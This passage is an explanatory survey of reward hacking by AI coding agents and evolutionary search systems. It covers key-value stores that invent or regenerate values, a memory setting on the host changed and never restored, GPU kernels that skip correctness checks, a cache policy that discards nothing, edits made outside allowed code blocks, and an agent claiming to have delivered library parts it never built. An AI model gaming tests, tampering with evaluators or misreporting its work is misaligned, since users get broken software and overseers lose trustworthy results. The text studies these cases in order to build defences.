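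This is ambiguity in Meyer's sense, and the agent implemented the wrong interpretation. The failure was easy to notice because the program crashed, and the agent gained nothing from the misinterpretation. The exploits were harder to catch because each one raised the score or left it unchanged while something else went wrong.

### Regenerating values instead of storing them

Checking a store requires knowing what each read should return. Jitskit's test program generated its values with a deterministic formula, which lets a checker recompute the right answer instead of keeping a second copy of all the data.

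One program also recomputed values, keeping only a 16-byte prefix for each key and running the formula inside Read. For values of *N* bytes, this reduced the data moved to and from its log, the file to which a store appends new data, by a factor of *N*/16. Krentsel and colleagues report that throughput rose about sixfold and that the program passed every correctness test. In real use, the store would have lost data that does not follow the formula, such as a user's photographs.

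Another program kept only a 25 MB bitmap, with one bit per key. It had no hash table or log, and it made up a value for each read. It reached 176.6 million operations per second, a 37-fold speedup.

Krentsel and colleagues trace the prefix exploit to two faults. The first is that the written requirements did not say a store must preserve whatever values its clients supply. They call this a *requirement gap*, which corresponds to a specification gap, and remark that few people would think to state this requirement, and "certainly we didn't!" The second is that the evaluation used predictable values, although real ones are arbitrary. They call this a *model gap*, meaning a difference between the conditions an evaluation assumes and those in the real world.

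They hold that the unwritten requirement and the predictable test data need separate repairs, because fixing one does not fix the other. In practice, better test data probably affects the search more, because a program can hardly return unpredictable values without storing them. The written requirement helps anyone reading the code decide whether a shortcut is allowed.

Jitskit's developers added a random tag to the formula, different in each run, and gave the auditor a rule that Read must not call a random-number generator or hash the key. The tag alone might not have been enough, because if every value in a run carries the same tag, a program could copy it from the first value it receives and regenerate the rest. The rule covers that case, but ordinary stores also hash the key during a read to find the stored value, so the auditor has to distinguish this from hashing used to generate the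 value.

A simpler repair, a checksum over each full value, worked against the bitmap program, presumably because the values it invented were not exact. A checksum could not have caught the prefix program, because that program returned the correct bytes.

### Dense keys

A hash table keeps its entries in numbered slots. Keys may be any numbers at all, so a *hash function* first scrambles the key, and the scrambled number determines the slot. This takes time, and the table must also handle collisions, in which two keys land on the same slot. One of Jitskit's programs skipped the hash function and computed

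slot = key & (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of slots. When *N* is a power of two, this is the remainder after dividing the key by *N*.

With eight slots and the keys 0 to 7, every key gets its own slot. But the keys 1000, 2000 and 3000 are all multiples of eight, so they all land in slot 0. Jitskit's test program had already converted its keys into a dense range of whole numbers, on which the shortcut worked perfectly and raised throughput by 17%.

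The auditor responded by rerunning the tests with keys scrambled by a random permutation that the coding agent could not see. This works only if the permutation spreads the keys over a much wider range, because shuffling the numbers from 0 to *N* − 1 among themselves would still leave each key with its own slot.

Whether the program was wrong depends on the workload card. If a card specified keys numbered consecutively from zero, as they might be when a database numbers its own rows, a competent engineer would index the array directly, because a hash function would waste time on every operation. The user would then accept the same program. The scrambled-key test would be a mistake under such a card, because it would reject a good design for failing on keys that never occur. A test that corrects one specification can make another worse, which is a good reason for people to review the auditor's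 tests before reusing them.

It seems reasonable, then, to let a design rely on a regularity if the card specifies it, and to treat a regularity found only in the test data as accidental. But card authors omit permissions as well as prohibitions. A user whose keys really are dense may not have thought to mention it, and if an auditor then bans the shortcut, the user's store is slower for no benefit. The agent cannot tell whether a regularity is accidental by studying the benchmark more closely, so it has to ask, or somebody has to decide whether to allow the shortcut.

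It also matters what happens when the regularity fails. The store that Jitskit built for traffic from Meta keeps values of up to seven bytes in the index entry, because many values in that traffic are short or empty. Longer values go to the log, so a change in the traffic would slow the store but would not lose data. The store also never frees old space in its log, because the recorded traffic is too short to use up the 1 TiB that each thread can address. The developers list both as design ideas that suit the workload, but they count the failure to reclaim space as a defect when they discuss readiness for production. The log has enough space only because the evaluation is short, and a long-running service would eventually fill it.

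DoltHub, a database company, met a similar problem when it used agents to build its database DoltLite. DoltHub (2026) explains that the agents had optimised for tables with whole-number keys because its benchmark, sysbench, tested those. A variant of the benchmark with text keys exposed what the company describes as a performance problem, not lost or corrupted data. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it suggests that the dense-key exploit was not peculiar to the Berkeley test program.

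### The torn read that ten audits missed

If one thread overwrites a value while another is reading it, the reader may receive a mixture. An old value AAAA and a new value BBBB could come back as BBAA. Locks prevent this by making one thread wait, but waiting is slow. Fast stores often use a *sequence lock* instead, which works as follows:

1. The reader notes a version number kept beside the value.
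2. It copies the value.
3. It looks at the version number again, and starts over if the number has changed.

Every write must change the version number, or the reader has no way to notice it.

Jitskit's store for the Meta traffic saved space by using one 8-byte word both to describe a value, including its location in the log, and as the value's version number. This was safe as long as every write changed the description. The agent then allowed threads to overwrite a value in place when the new value had the same size as the old one. Such a write left the word unchanged, so a thread reading the value partway through the write would find the same version number before and after its read and accept a mixture of old and new data.

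The correctness check found 3 torn reads among 675 million, or one in 225 million, a fault so rare that an ordinary unit test would almost certainly miss it. Ten passes of code audit had missed it too. The check could detect the fault because the test program put each key inside its value, which made damaged values recognisable. The repair allowed in-place overwriting only when the new value was strictly smaller than the old one, so that each overwrite changes the word.

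Jitskit's developers classify this as a violation of an unwritten invariant, which is odd because their requirements card explicitly bans torn reads. Going by the card as published, the evaluator had not tested that requirement enough, which makes this an evaluator gap. Under the later definitions of Krentsel and colleagues, it would not count as reward hacking at all. They reserve that term for exploits of missing requirements or unrealistic test conditions, and use *evaluation gap* for cases where a test fails to enforce a stated requirement. More reads, or a proof, can close such a gap.

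### Nine exploits in four classes

The developers catalogued nine exploits from four runs. They call the classes specification mismatch, workload overfit, apparatus exploit and sandbox escape.

| Class | What the agent did | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification mismatch | Identified each key by a 32-bit hash and never compared the full 64-bit key | 0.06% wrong results | Checksums over full values; tests of about a billion operations |
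| Specification mismatch | Let one thread write into another thread's buffer | 0.06% of reads torn | Keys inside values; an audit rule that threads write only to their own buffers |
| Specification mismatch | Overwrote values of equal size in place | 3 torn reads in 675 million | Keys inside values |
| Workload overfit | Used the key itself as the slot number | 17% more throughput | Keys scrambled differently in each run |
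| Workload overfit | Kept one bit per key and made up the values | 37 times the throughput | Checksums over full values |
| Workload overfit | Kept a 16-byte prefix and regenerated the value | *N*/16 times less log traffic | A random tag in each run; an audit rule about Read |
| Apparatus exploit | Capped values at 64 KB for the new store and at 4 KB for its rival | A false gain of 85% | Identical caps; a comparison of the two test programs |
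| Apparatus exploit | Took all three paired measurements in one warm-up period | A gain of 2.1%, which vanished with more runs | At least six pairs, across separate warm-ups |
| Sandbox escape | Changed a memory setting on the host machine and never restored it | 24 GB of memory tied up | A comparison of system settings before and after each run |

Six of the nine cases affect the store itself. The other three affect the measurement or the machine around it, as GenProg did when it deleted its target files. The warm-up case looks more like ordinary experimental error than the product of a search, since people also trust results from too few measurements, but it belongs in the list because it still produces a misleading score.

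The size of a gain does not reliably indicate an exploit. A programmer who saw throughput rise by 37 times would probably open the code straight away, but a rise of 17% or 2% is about the size of a real improvement. Even so, code-level audit could not detect two of the exploits, the bitmap program and the same-size torn read. Only the correctness check or direct human review exposed them.

### The Cachelib run

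The developers followed one run in detail. It used recorded traffic from Cachelib, Meta's caching system, with 63.4 million keys and about 54 GB of values, and it had 8 GB of memory. Jitskit ran for 50 rounds, and its final store was 1.40 times as fast as FASTER.

The agents made their first lasting improvement in round 5, when they began storing very short values inside the index entry. They then introduced the dense-key shortcut, but it failed the scrambled-key test, so they had to add a real hash function, which reduced throughput by 17%. A purely automatic search would have kept the faster version, because the original tests did not penalise it.

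In round 20 the memory budget caused another problem, different from the earlier one. The agents enlarged the buffers that each thread used for writing, the operating system counted the resulting file pages against the store's budget, and throughput collapsed. The critic identified the cause, and by round 23 the store was writing those pages to disk promptly and dropping them from memory. In this case the evaluator measured the right quantity, and the penalty pushed the search towards a better design.

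The run took less than 12 hours and cost $79, or about $1.50 per round. The planner and coder accounted for roughly 90% of the cost, the critic for 9% and the auditor for 1%. The auditor cost less than a dollar in total because it ran only once every 15 rounds. At that interval, an exploit can survive for several rounds while other changes build on it. More frequent audits would have been affordable.

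The $79 covers the use of the model but not human labour. The developers found that generating programs was cheap compared with the work of bringing the agent's measurements closer to what people wanted, but they did not quantify that work. People had to build the test program, choose the traffic, examine suspicious gains and decide which to allow.

It is also unclear how much the auditor contributed. The developers say in their summary that it caught the dense-key index, the writes into another thread's buffer and the same-size torn read. In their detailed account, however, the auditor's scrambled-key test exposed the dense-key index, but the correctness check detected the torn reads in the other two cases. The auditor then supplied a rule for the buffer exploit that allowed only the thread that owned a buffer to write to it.

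Krentsel and colleagues give a general reason to expect such misses. A reviewer that works from the same requirements and the same assumptions about the environment can overlook the same omissions, and adding more such reviewers may bring more scrutiny without new evidence. Jitskit's auditor did recognise the dense-key problem, so an automated reviewer can sometimes supply a requirement that the cards lack. Ten readings of the code missed the torn read, and finding it took hundreds of millions of test reads.

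### How fast the stores were

Jitskit's stores beat comparable existing stores on all 18 specifications that its developers tried. These covered artificial traffic with various memory budgets, value sizes and mixes of operations, as well as recorded traffic from Meta, Tencent and Twitter. On the recorded traffic, Jitskit's stores were between 1.07 and 1.40 times as fast as FASTER. The largest gain came on a workload in which 95% of operations were writes and no small group of keys dominated, where Jitskit's store was 4.6 times as fast as the best existing one.

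Jitskit's large gain came from giving each thread its own log. FASTER and its successor F2 append every write to a single shared log, so 16 threads compete for the same position at its end. On a balanced mix of reads and writes with 8 GB of memory, FASTER evicted the oldest data even when clients were still reading it, while the new store kept recently used values and ran 2.3 times as fast. The developers say that most of the gains came from combining known techniques to suit each workload.

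Tuning the existing stores' settings did not make them as fast as Jitskit's. The best setting tried improved FASTER by up to 14%, but Jitskit's stores were still at least 1.13 times as fast as any tuned store in that comparison. The developers acknowledge that they did not search the settings exhaustively.

Plain Claude Code, given the same model, cards and number of rounds, produced exploits on several of the 18 specifications and was otherwise slower than Jitskit, by up to 5.4 times. Its exploits included the dense-key array, a store that cut values to a fixed length, and a store for Tencent's photo traffic that regenerated values from a prefix. Another store postponed updates to its index until the validation phase, which was not timed.

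This comparison supports the whole pipeline but does not isolate the auditor's contribution, because plain Claude Code also lacked the planner and the critic. The developers tested some parts separately. On one workload, the coder alone reached 1.93 million operations per second, adding the planner raised this to 2.13 million, and adding the critic raised it to 2.14 million. None of the three versions failed a correctness test, but this is weak evidence about exploits, because the programs of concern are the ones that pass.

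The evidence for the auditor therefore comes from what it did in observed runs. A more direct experiment would run the full loop several times with the auditor and several times without it, then check the winners for exploits using held-out tests. If exploits were just as common in both groups, the correctness check would be responsible for most of the exploits prevented.

### What the stores still lacked

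The developers also compared the finished designs with the requirements of production software. No design reclaimed space from old data, because 30 seconds of traffic never filled the log. Several would reach a fixed size limit after the benchmark ended and then stop with an error. One would silently overwrite old keys. FASTER reclaims space continuously, so part of the new stores' measured advantage may come from not doing this work.

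Another design, built for read-heavy traffic, searched for a free slot for each write and dropped the write if it found none within 64 slots. The code included a comment that this "should be extremely rare". Faults like these are evaluator gaps, and longer runs, more varied traffic and deliberate stress could expose them.

Other faults came from the cards. When a card gave a single value size, the design fixed that size in its code and silently cut or padded any value of another length. The card arguably permits a fixed size, but few users would accept losing the end of a longer value without an error message. Every design also stopped all writes while it saved a *checkpoint*, a snapshot from which the store can recover after a crash. This satisfied the written crash rule. Users of a live service would usually expect writes to continue during a checkpoint, but nobody had stated that requirement.

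The developers think the hardest failures are those where skipping a rare, slow path improves the score and no test covers that path. The 64-slot limit is an example, since handling the overflow properly would add code and time for an event the benchmark hardly ever produces. They think richer testing may not be enough here and some form of verification is probably necessary.

A later paper on database engines, *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026), takes that route. Agents write both the program and a proof that it meets a formal specification, and a tool checks the proof. The specification files are read-only and the check runs in an isolated environment, so the agents cannot make their task easier by changing what they have to prove. A valid proof covers every case the specification allows, however rare. But the person writing the specification would still have had to think of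 the rule about writes during a checkpoint.

For requirements of that kind, Krentsel and colleagues suggest testing a new store on recorded production traffic, then releasing it to a small group of users, with a way to undo the change. For the value-regenerating store, they suggest a monitor that compares the values returned with those originally written. They conclude that, without such safeguards, critical systems written from scratch by agents cannot yet be justified to a high level of assurance. But they consider the method practical where operating conditions are tightly bounded and a failure would do little harm.

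## Evolved programs scored by a benchmark

Jitskit's planner proposed one design per round. *Evolutionary program search* instead keeps a population of programs and makes new ones from those that score well. GenProg already worked this way, but it varied code more or less blindly. In current systems a language model writes the variations, so a single edit can implement an idea. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which mathematicians have used to look for new constructions. Several of the projects below run on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

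Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that these systems share:

1. The software picks a parent program, favouring high scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, the problem description and a request for improvements.
3. A language model replies with an edit, usually a *diff*, which lists passages to replace.
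4. An evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into a database, which supplies the next parent.

The loop runs hundreds or thousands of times. To stop it from settling too early on one solution, many systems keep several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copy the best programs from one to another.

### How one exploit takes over

In the earlier toy model, an exploit did harm only by winning, but in an evolutionary search it can also spread through its offspring. In the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues took from OpenEvolve, each island holds at most five programs, and in 70% of draws the parent comes from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is a single program. An exploit with the highest score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of new programs there. Most of its offspring would inherit the exploit and displace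 lower-scoring programs without it. After every 50 programs, the software copies the best ones to neighbouring islands, so with five islands in a ring, the exploit could reach all of them within about 200 programs.

Legitimate improvements cannot displace a program that exploits the benchmark. Ishibashi and colleagues tested their system on a standard geometry problem, placing 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, to maximise the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.6358. When a strong model ran without any check for exploits, the search recorded scores above 10 billion.

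An exploit need not take over every program in a run. The researchers discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining packing from the same runs scored 2.63599. Either that packing appeared before the exploit, or a lineage that didn't use the exploit survived alongside it.

### GPU kernels

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, includes ready-made kernels, and a faster replacement saves money every time a model runs. In KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks, a language model receives PyTorch code and has to write an equivalent in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors.

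In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search and language models to write kernels. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch. It wanted kernels that gave the same results in less time, and its evaluator was supposed to check the results and time the run.

Outside testers could not confirm the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. Sakana then issued a correction admitting that in a number of cases the exploit had allowed the system "to avoid checking for correctness" (quoted in the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

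This was an evaluator gap, because everyone had agreed that the output must be correct. Such exploits are possible when a candidate and its evaluator share a machine. For example, if the evaluator computes the correct answer first and leaves it in memory that the kernel can read, the kernel can return that answer without computing anything.

Sakana later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, presented in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). The paper includes kernels that pass KernelBench's own checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, so Sakana's first evaluator was not the only one with this weakness. The new benchmark can also test the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust a network's weights.

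The first system produced an archive of about 30,000 kernels, and later researchers have had to clean it before using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, a reviewing step started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If that kernel gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, the step rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

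Kernel benchmarks were still changing in 2026. A January survey, *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), described existing systems as vulnerable to reward hacking. In July, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) enabled TF32, a number format that speeds up matrix multiplication with some loss of precision, in the PyTorch baseline, because a slow baseline inflates the measured speedups. It also added hidden tests with four input distributions and recorded peak memory use. Across seven models, the reported gains depended heavily on how the baseline was set up.

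The hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* work as held-out tests because each model gets only one attempt. The paper warns that if an agent had several attempts and was told which hidden tests it had failed, it could adjust its kernel to those inputs without fixing the underlying bug. The paper suggests having a language model read each kernel, guess its weak point (such as an assumption that inputs are positive) and write a test for it.

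*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, measured how often gains on a public set of evaluations fail to carry over to a held-out set. Agents improved code over many steps and could see only the public set. The study covered three frontier models, five agent configurations and thousands of runs. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations raised the public score without improving the held-out one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic optimisation problems, the figure was 46.8%.

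The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, as the toy model would suggest for a longer search. However, the study counts every public gain without a held-out gain as reward hacking. That includes programs merely tuned too closely to the public tasks, which is closer to regressional Goodhart than to a disabled correctness check. The figures are good evidence that public scores mislead, but they do not measure the rate of outright exploits.

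The same study tested a simple remedy called retrospection, in which the agent criticises its own work either at random moments or after a large jump in the public score. Retrospection cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently help, and it made the problem worse in some settings.

### A cache policy that discarded nothing

A language model stores numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it writes. With a long prompt, this *KV cache* can take up more memory than the model itself. An *eviction policy* decides which tokens to drop from it. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for a policy that discards most of the cache with little loss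 of accuracy.

Each candidate consisted of two functions. One gave every token an importance score, and the other returned the positions of the tokens to keep, within a stated budget. The evaluator measured the model's accuracy on part of RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks such as finding a planted fact. It did not check how many positions the second function returned.

Suppose five tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and the budget is two. The selection function reorders the tokens' positions, counted from zero, so that the two highest-scoring tokens come last, for example 0, 4, 2, 3, 1. A final instruction, `[-k:]`, keeps only the last two entries, 3 and 1. In two of four runs, the language model deleted that instruction. The function then returned all five positions, so the surrounding software kept all five tokens.

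Both policies scored 95.6, while the model with its full cache scored 95.7. That was suspiciously close. The researchers inspected the policies token by token and found that neither had discarded anything. They restored the missing instruction and tested again with 88% of the cache discarded. One policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. Five existing methods scored between 42.2 and 70.6 on the same test, so the first policy was respectable and the second was worse than all of them. The earlier scores could not have shown this difference, because a policy's importance scores have no effect on the result when it keeps every token. Selection therefore cannot improve those importance scores.

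Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to require exactly as many positions as the budget allows, with no repeats and none out of range. A candidate that breaks these rules now counts as invalid, whatever its accuracy. The budget had always been part of the task, so this change fixed a gap in the evaluator without changing the task itself.

The rule is looser for policies that keep or drop tokens in blocks, since a whole number of blocks rarely matches the budget. These policies must return a non-empty list of valid, unrepeated positions, and the lists must be the same length for all prompts processed together. A policy that keeps every block satisfies those conditions, so the looser rule is safe only if the code that chooses the number of blocks stays intact.

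### The contract gap

The researchers also rewrote the *seed*, the program from which the search starts. Comments in the new seed marked the beginning and end of the block that the language model was supposed to edit, which contained only the scoring formula. The selection function was outside the block, and according to a note in the code, the markers protected the scoring logic.

They launched three runs of 1,500 rounds from this seed, and one finished. By round 1,073 the search had found a policy that scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded, just short of the 91.2 scored by FRC, the team's best policy. In round 1,264 a new program took the lead with a score of 95.6. In that program, the language model had rewritten the selection function, which was outside the marked block, and had removed the same instruction as before. The search did not keep the policy from round 1,073.

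Poudel and colleagues use "contract gap" to mean the difference between what the seed's comments stated and what OpenEvolve enforced. They had assumed that OpenEvolve would reject edits outside the markers, but it applied an edit wherever the passage to be replaced occurred in the file. Their paper describes the language model's prompt inconsistently. According to one appendix, OpenEvolve's default prompt never mentioned the markers, but according to another, the prompt asked for changes to the marked region. OpenEvolve would have accepted the edit in either case. Earlier in the same run, another stray edit had cut a data structure outside the marked region from 22 fields to 5.

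A working length check would also have stopped the second exploit, because the policy again returned every position. The policy received a score, so the check cannot have been active in that run, although the paper presents it as the response to the first exploit. Poudel and colleagues propose three repairs: about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the markers, a sentence in the prompt about the rule, and an evaluator check for policies that return every token or the wrong number of tokens.

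The revisions that improved the policy most were unrelated to exploits. The team initially searched for policies that discarded only 12% of the cache, assuming without measurement that a policy good at mild compression would also be good at heavy compression. The best policy scored 85.5 at 12% but trailed existing methods by about 40 points at 83%. The team then moved the search to 83% and reviewed 17 candidate signals from the literature. The resulting seed scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and the final search added about 0.2.

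The choice of benchmark remains a weak point. RULER tests how well a model finds particular facts. On LongBench-v2, which tests understanding of long documents, FRC answered 18.7% of questions correctly and an existing method answered 26.4%, again with 83% of the cache discarded. A further 500-round search aimed at LongBench-v2 did not improve on its starting program.

### Experts without replicas

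In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) applied three search frameworks, including OpenEvolve, to ten problems in computer systems research. They argue that such problems suit automated search because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking that a load balancer has scheduled every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. However, the exploits in their own experiments show that someone still has to think of the checks.

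One problem came from *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only some of them. Popular experts overload the processors they run on, so a balancing program makes extra copies, called replicas, and spreads them across processors. The written task was to choose the number of replicas for each expert and assign them to processors so that the load was even and the balancing program ran quickly. The evaluator combined the program's running time with a measure of balance, the average load per processor divided by the maximum load, which is 1 when all loads are equal.

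One candidate balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required every expert to have at least one replica. The project's best program matched the balance of an unpublished implementation from a frontier laboratory and took 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5. The relative importance of balance and speed remained unsettled. The researchers weighted the two equally but say they struggled with this choice. Deciding how to weight them is the coordination problem in Yan and Cheng's scheme.

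In two other problems, the language model tampered with code around the part it was meant to improve. A program for placing AI models on processors had to stay within a memory limit stored in a variable. The language model deleted the variable. Reading the limit then caused an error, which the new program caught before carrying on, so nothing enforced the limit. The other task was to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds, and a candidate cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

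Both cases occurred when the model was allowed to rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues observed that reward hacking is more frequent and harder to spot with full rewrites than with diffs, and they recommend starting with diffs. They add that diffs would have protected the memory limit, since it could be placed outside the editable block. The cache experiment contradicts this, because OpenEvolve applied a diff to code outside the block. A diff limits how much the model changes at once, but it protects the rest of the file only if the software rejects edits outside the editable block.

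The group also found that an evaluator can give the search too much detail. In a scheduling problem, the program had to finish jobs on time using cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any moment. When the search received only the average cost, the resulting program cut costs by 7.7%. Details of the five worst scenarios raised the saving to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every scenario reduced it to 10.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, the same danger that *KernelBench-Verified* identifies in feedback from hidden tests.

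### Which repairs change the specification

| Repair | Does it change the specification? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Require a replica of every expert | Yes | Other requirements may be missing |
| Check the number of tokens kept | No, the budget was already written | The check covers only this one rule |
| Reject edits outside a marked block | No, but it limits the designs available | The model can write an exploit inside the block |
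| Overwrite important settings at run time | Not in words, but it can forbid legitimate ideas | The model can exploit any setting left alone |
| Have a second agent review each candidate | Not in words, but the reviewer applies its own reading of the task | The reviewer can miss an exploit |

Somebody had to decide that a balancer may not drop an expert that receives no traffic in the recorded data, because that expert might still be needed later. The replica rule depended on that decision. Checking the number of tokens kept required no similar decision, because everyone already had a budget to compare it with.

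Protecting the evaluator can narrow the specification as a side effect. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) describes a search environment built around the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. In the search, a language model may edit any part of the training program. When the program runs, the environment restores the official training and validation data and its own loss function, the formula that measures the trained model's error, so a program gains nothing by redefining the error. The search beat the existing record of 175.2 seconds with a time of 172.68. Jin and colleagues accept that this protection also blocks legitimate innovations in how to calculate the loss. Such innovations still fall within the contest's aim, but no program in this environment can benefit from them.

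Restoring settings at run time is more reliable than asking the model not to change them, because it works no matter what the model has edited. It would probably have countered the deletion of the memory limit, but it would not have helped with the zero-weight experts, because the harm there came from choices the candidate was supposed to make.

Blocking one way to cheat a benchmark can leave another open. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks. Locking the evaluation code stopped every attempt to tamper with the score, but training on the test data still succeeded every time until they also blocked access to those files.

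Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of guidance for AlphaEvolve users, mixes both sorts of repair. If the search raises one part of a combined score and neglects the others, the guidance is to lower that part's weight. If it accepts a penalty for breaking a constraint because the gain is larger, users should raise the penalty, or write into the problem description that such solutions are invalid regardless of score. These changes restate what the user wants. The rest of the guidance protects the evaluator:

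- Reject programs that use certain risky commands.
- Confirm that code outside the editable block is unchanged.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a run that finishes in microseconds, since the answer is probably built in.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model cannot see.

If the selection function was open to editing at the time, as it appears to have been, the check on code outside the block would have caught the second cache exploit but not the first. Running the program twice would have caught neither, because a policy that keeps everything does so on every run. Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but give candidates the same inputs to adapt to in every round. This makes its advice to validate winners on held-out data more important.

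A reviewer can look for exploits that nobody has listed. Jitskit's auditor did this once every 15 rounds, while Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, does it for every candidate. After a program is scored, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Programs that fail this review cannot become parents of new candidates.

On the circle problem, the reviewer rejected 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger of two models, and 16.6% when that model could also consult the history of earlier attempts. The reviewer rejected none from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The weaker model also served as the reviewer throughout, so it may have missed some exploits. But when the weaker model wrote programs without a reviewer,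 no absurd scores appeared, which supports the conclusion for crude exploits. The evidence for a general trend is weak because it comes from two models on one problem, with two runs per condition.

It is less clear that the reviews improved the search. The paper claims that they did for the stronger model, but its table does not support this. Without access to the history, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without reviews. With access, it was 2.63110 with reviews and 2.63599 without. Reviews also use part of the budget, leaving less for new programs.

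The unreviewed runs look this good only because the researchers could remove the exploits afterwards. Circles that fit inside the square cannot cover more than its area, so the radii of 26 of them cannot add up to more than about 2.88, and any score above 3 must be false. A kernel's running time or a cache policy's accuracy usually has no such sharp limit. On those tasks, somebody would have to read the winning programs to find out which ones did not use exploits.

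## Software built to pass a test suite

A GPU kernel is short enough for a person to read in full, but a coding agent that writes a database or a compiler may produce tens of thousands of lines. Few developers will ever read that much code, so they run a test suite instead. The agent runs the same suite while it works, so the tests that developers use as evidence that the software works are also the score the agent is trying to raise.

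The tests displace the written specification because the agent reads the task description at the start but sees test results after every round of edits. Those results show which behaviour is still missing and often determine when the work is finished. A requirement without a test never produces a failure, so nothing in the loop prompts the agent to return to it. *The Check Becomes the Spec*, a blog essay, states the general rule that any check an agent can see "becomes the de facto spec".

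### A library that nothing used

The essay draws on an experiment at Microsoft. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The original used React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and the copy had to use Angular, another such toolkit. The original served as the specification of behaviour, and 222 browser tests checked whether the copy behaved the same way. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. The task file asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos", but no test checked these requirements.

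GitHub's Copilot command-line agent did the task nine times with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine times with GPT-5.5. In some runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the others, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of the runs with test access included a warning that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. The other half had no warning and less guidance about how to work.

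Ma and colleagues then examined four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and grid navigation. The table lists a part as hollow if the library lacked it or if the demonstration page ran its own copy instead of the library's.

| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a hollow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
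| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, no warning | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161 to 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, no warning | 221 to 222 | 3 of 3 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library was sound.

To confirm that a part was unused, the researchers replaced its code with instructions that do nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the page did use made 12 of the 29 fail. In another run, GPT-5.5 produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet in its closing message it listed "standalone table primitives" among what it had delivered.

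The written task asked for reusability but nobody measured it, which makes this an evaluator gap. *The Check Becomes the Spec* suggests a further check that could close the gap by importing the finished library from outside, as a stranger would. Other omissions were smaller. Every Claude run without the test suite included a packaging file and at least ten files of its own tests, but no Claude run with the suite included either, even when the library was sound.

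Lack of skill can't explain the Claude results, because in four runs Claude passed all 222 tests with a library that the demonstration page used. GPT-5.5's best score with a sound library was 173, so it may have found the last behaviours easier to get working in the demonstration page. The comparison with the runs without tests is also imperfect, because none of those runs produced a demonstration page, which left no second place to put the code.

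### Features that work only alone

*SpecBench*, a benchmark that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues released in May 2026, measures a more general failure, in which software passes tests of its separate features but breaks when someone uses the features together.

The benchmark has 30 tasks by the paper's count, although the full list has 31 entries. They range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The reference versions run from about 1,500 lines of code to 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite, in which each test covers one feature. A hidden suite tests those features in combination. For an SQL database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations,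 and the reference version passes both suites.

The *reward hacking gap* is the difference between two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

On the SQL task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code handled each kind of operation separately, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added.

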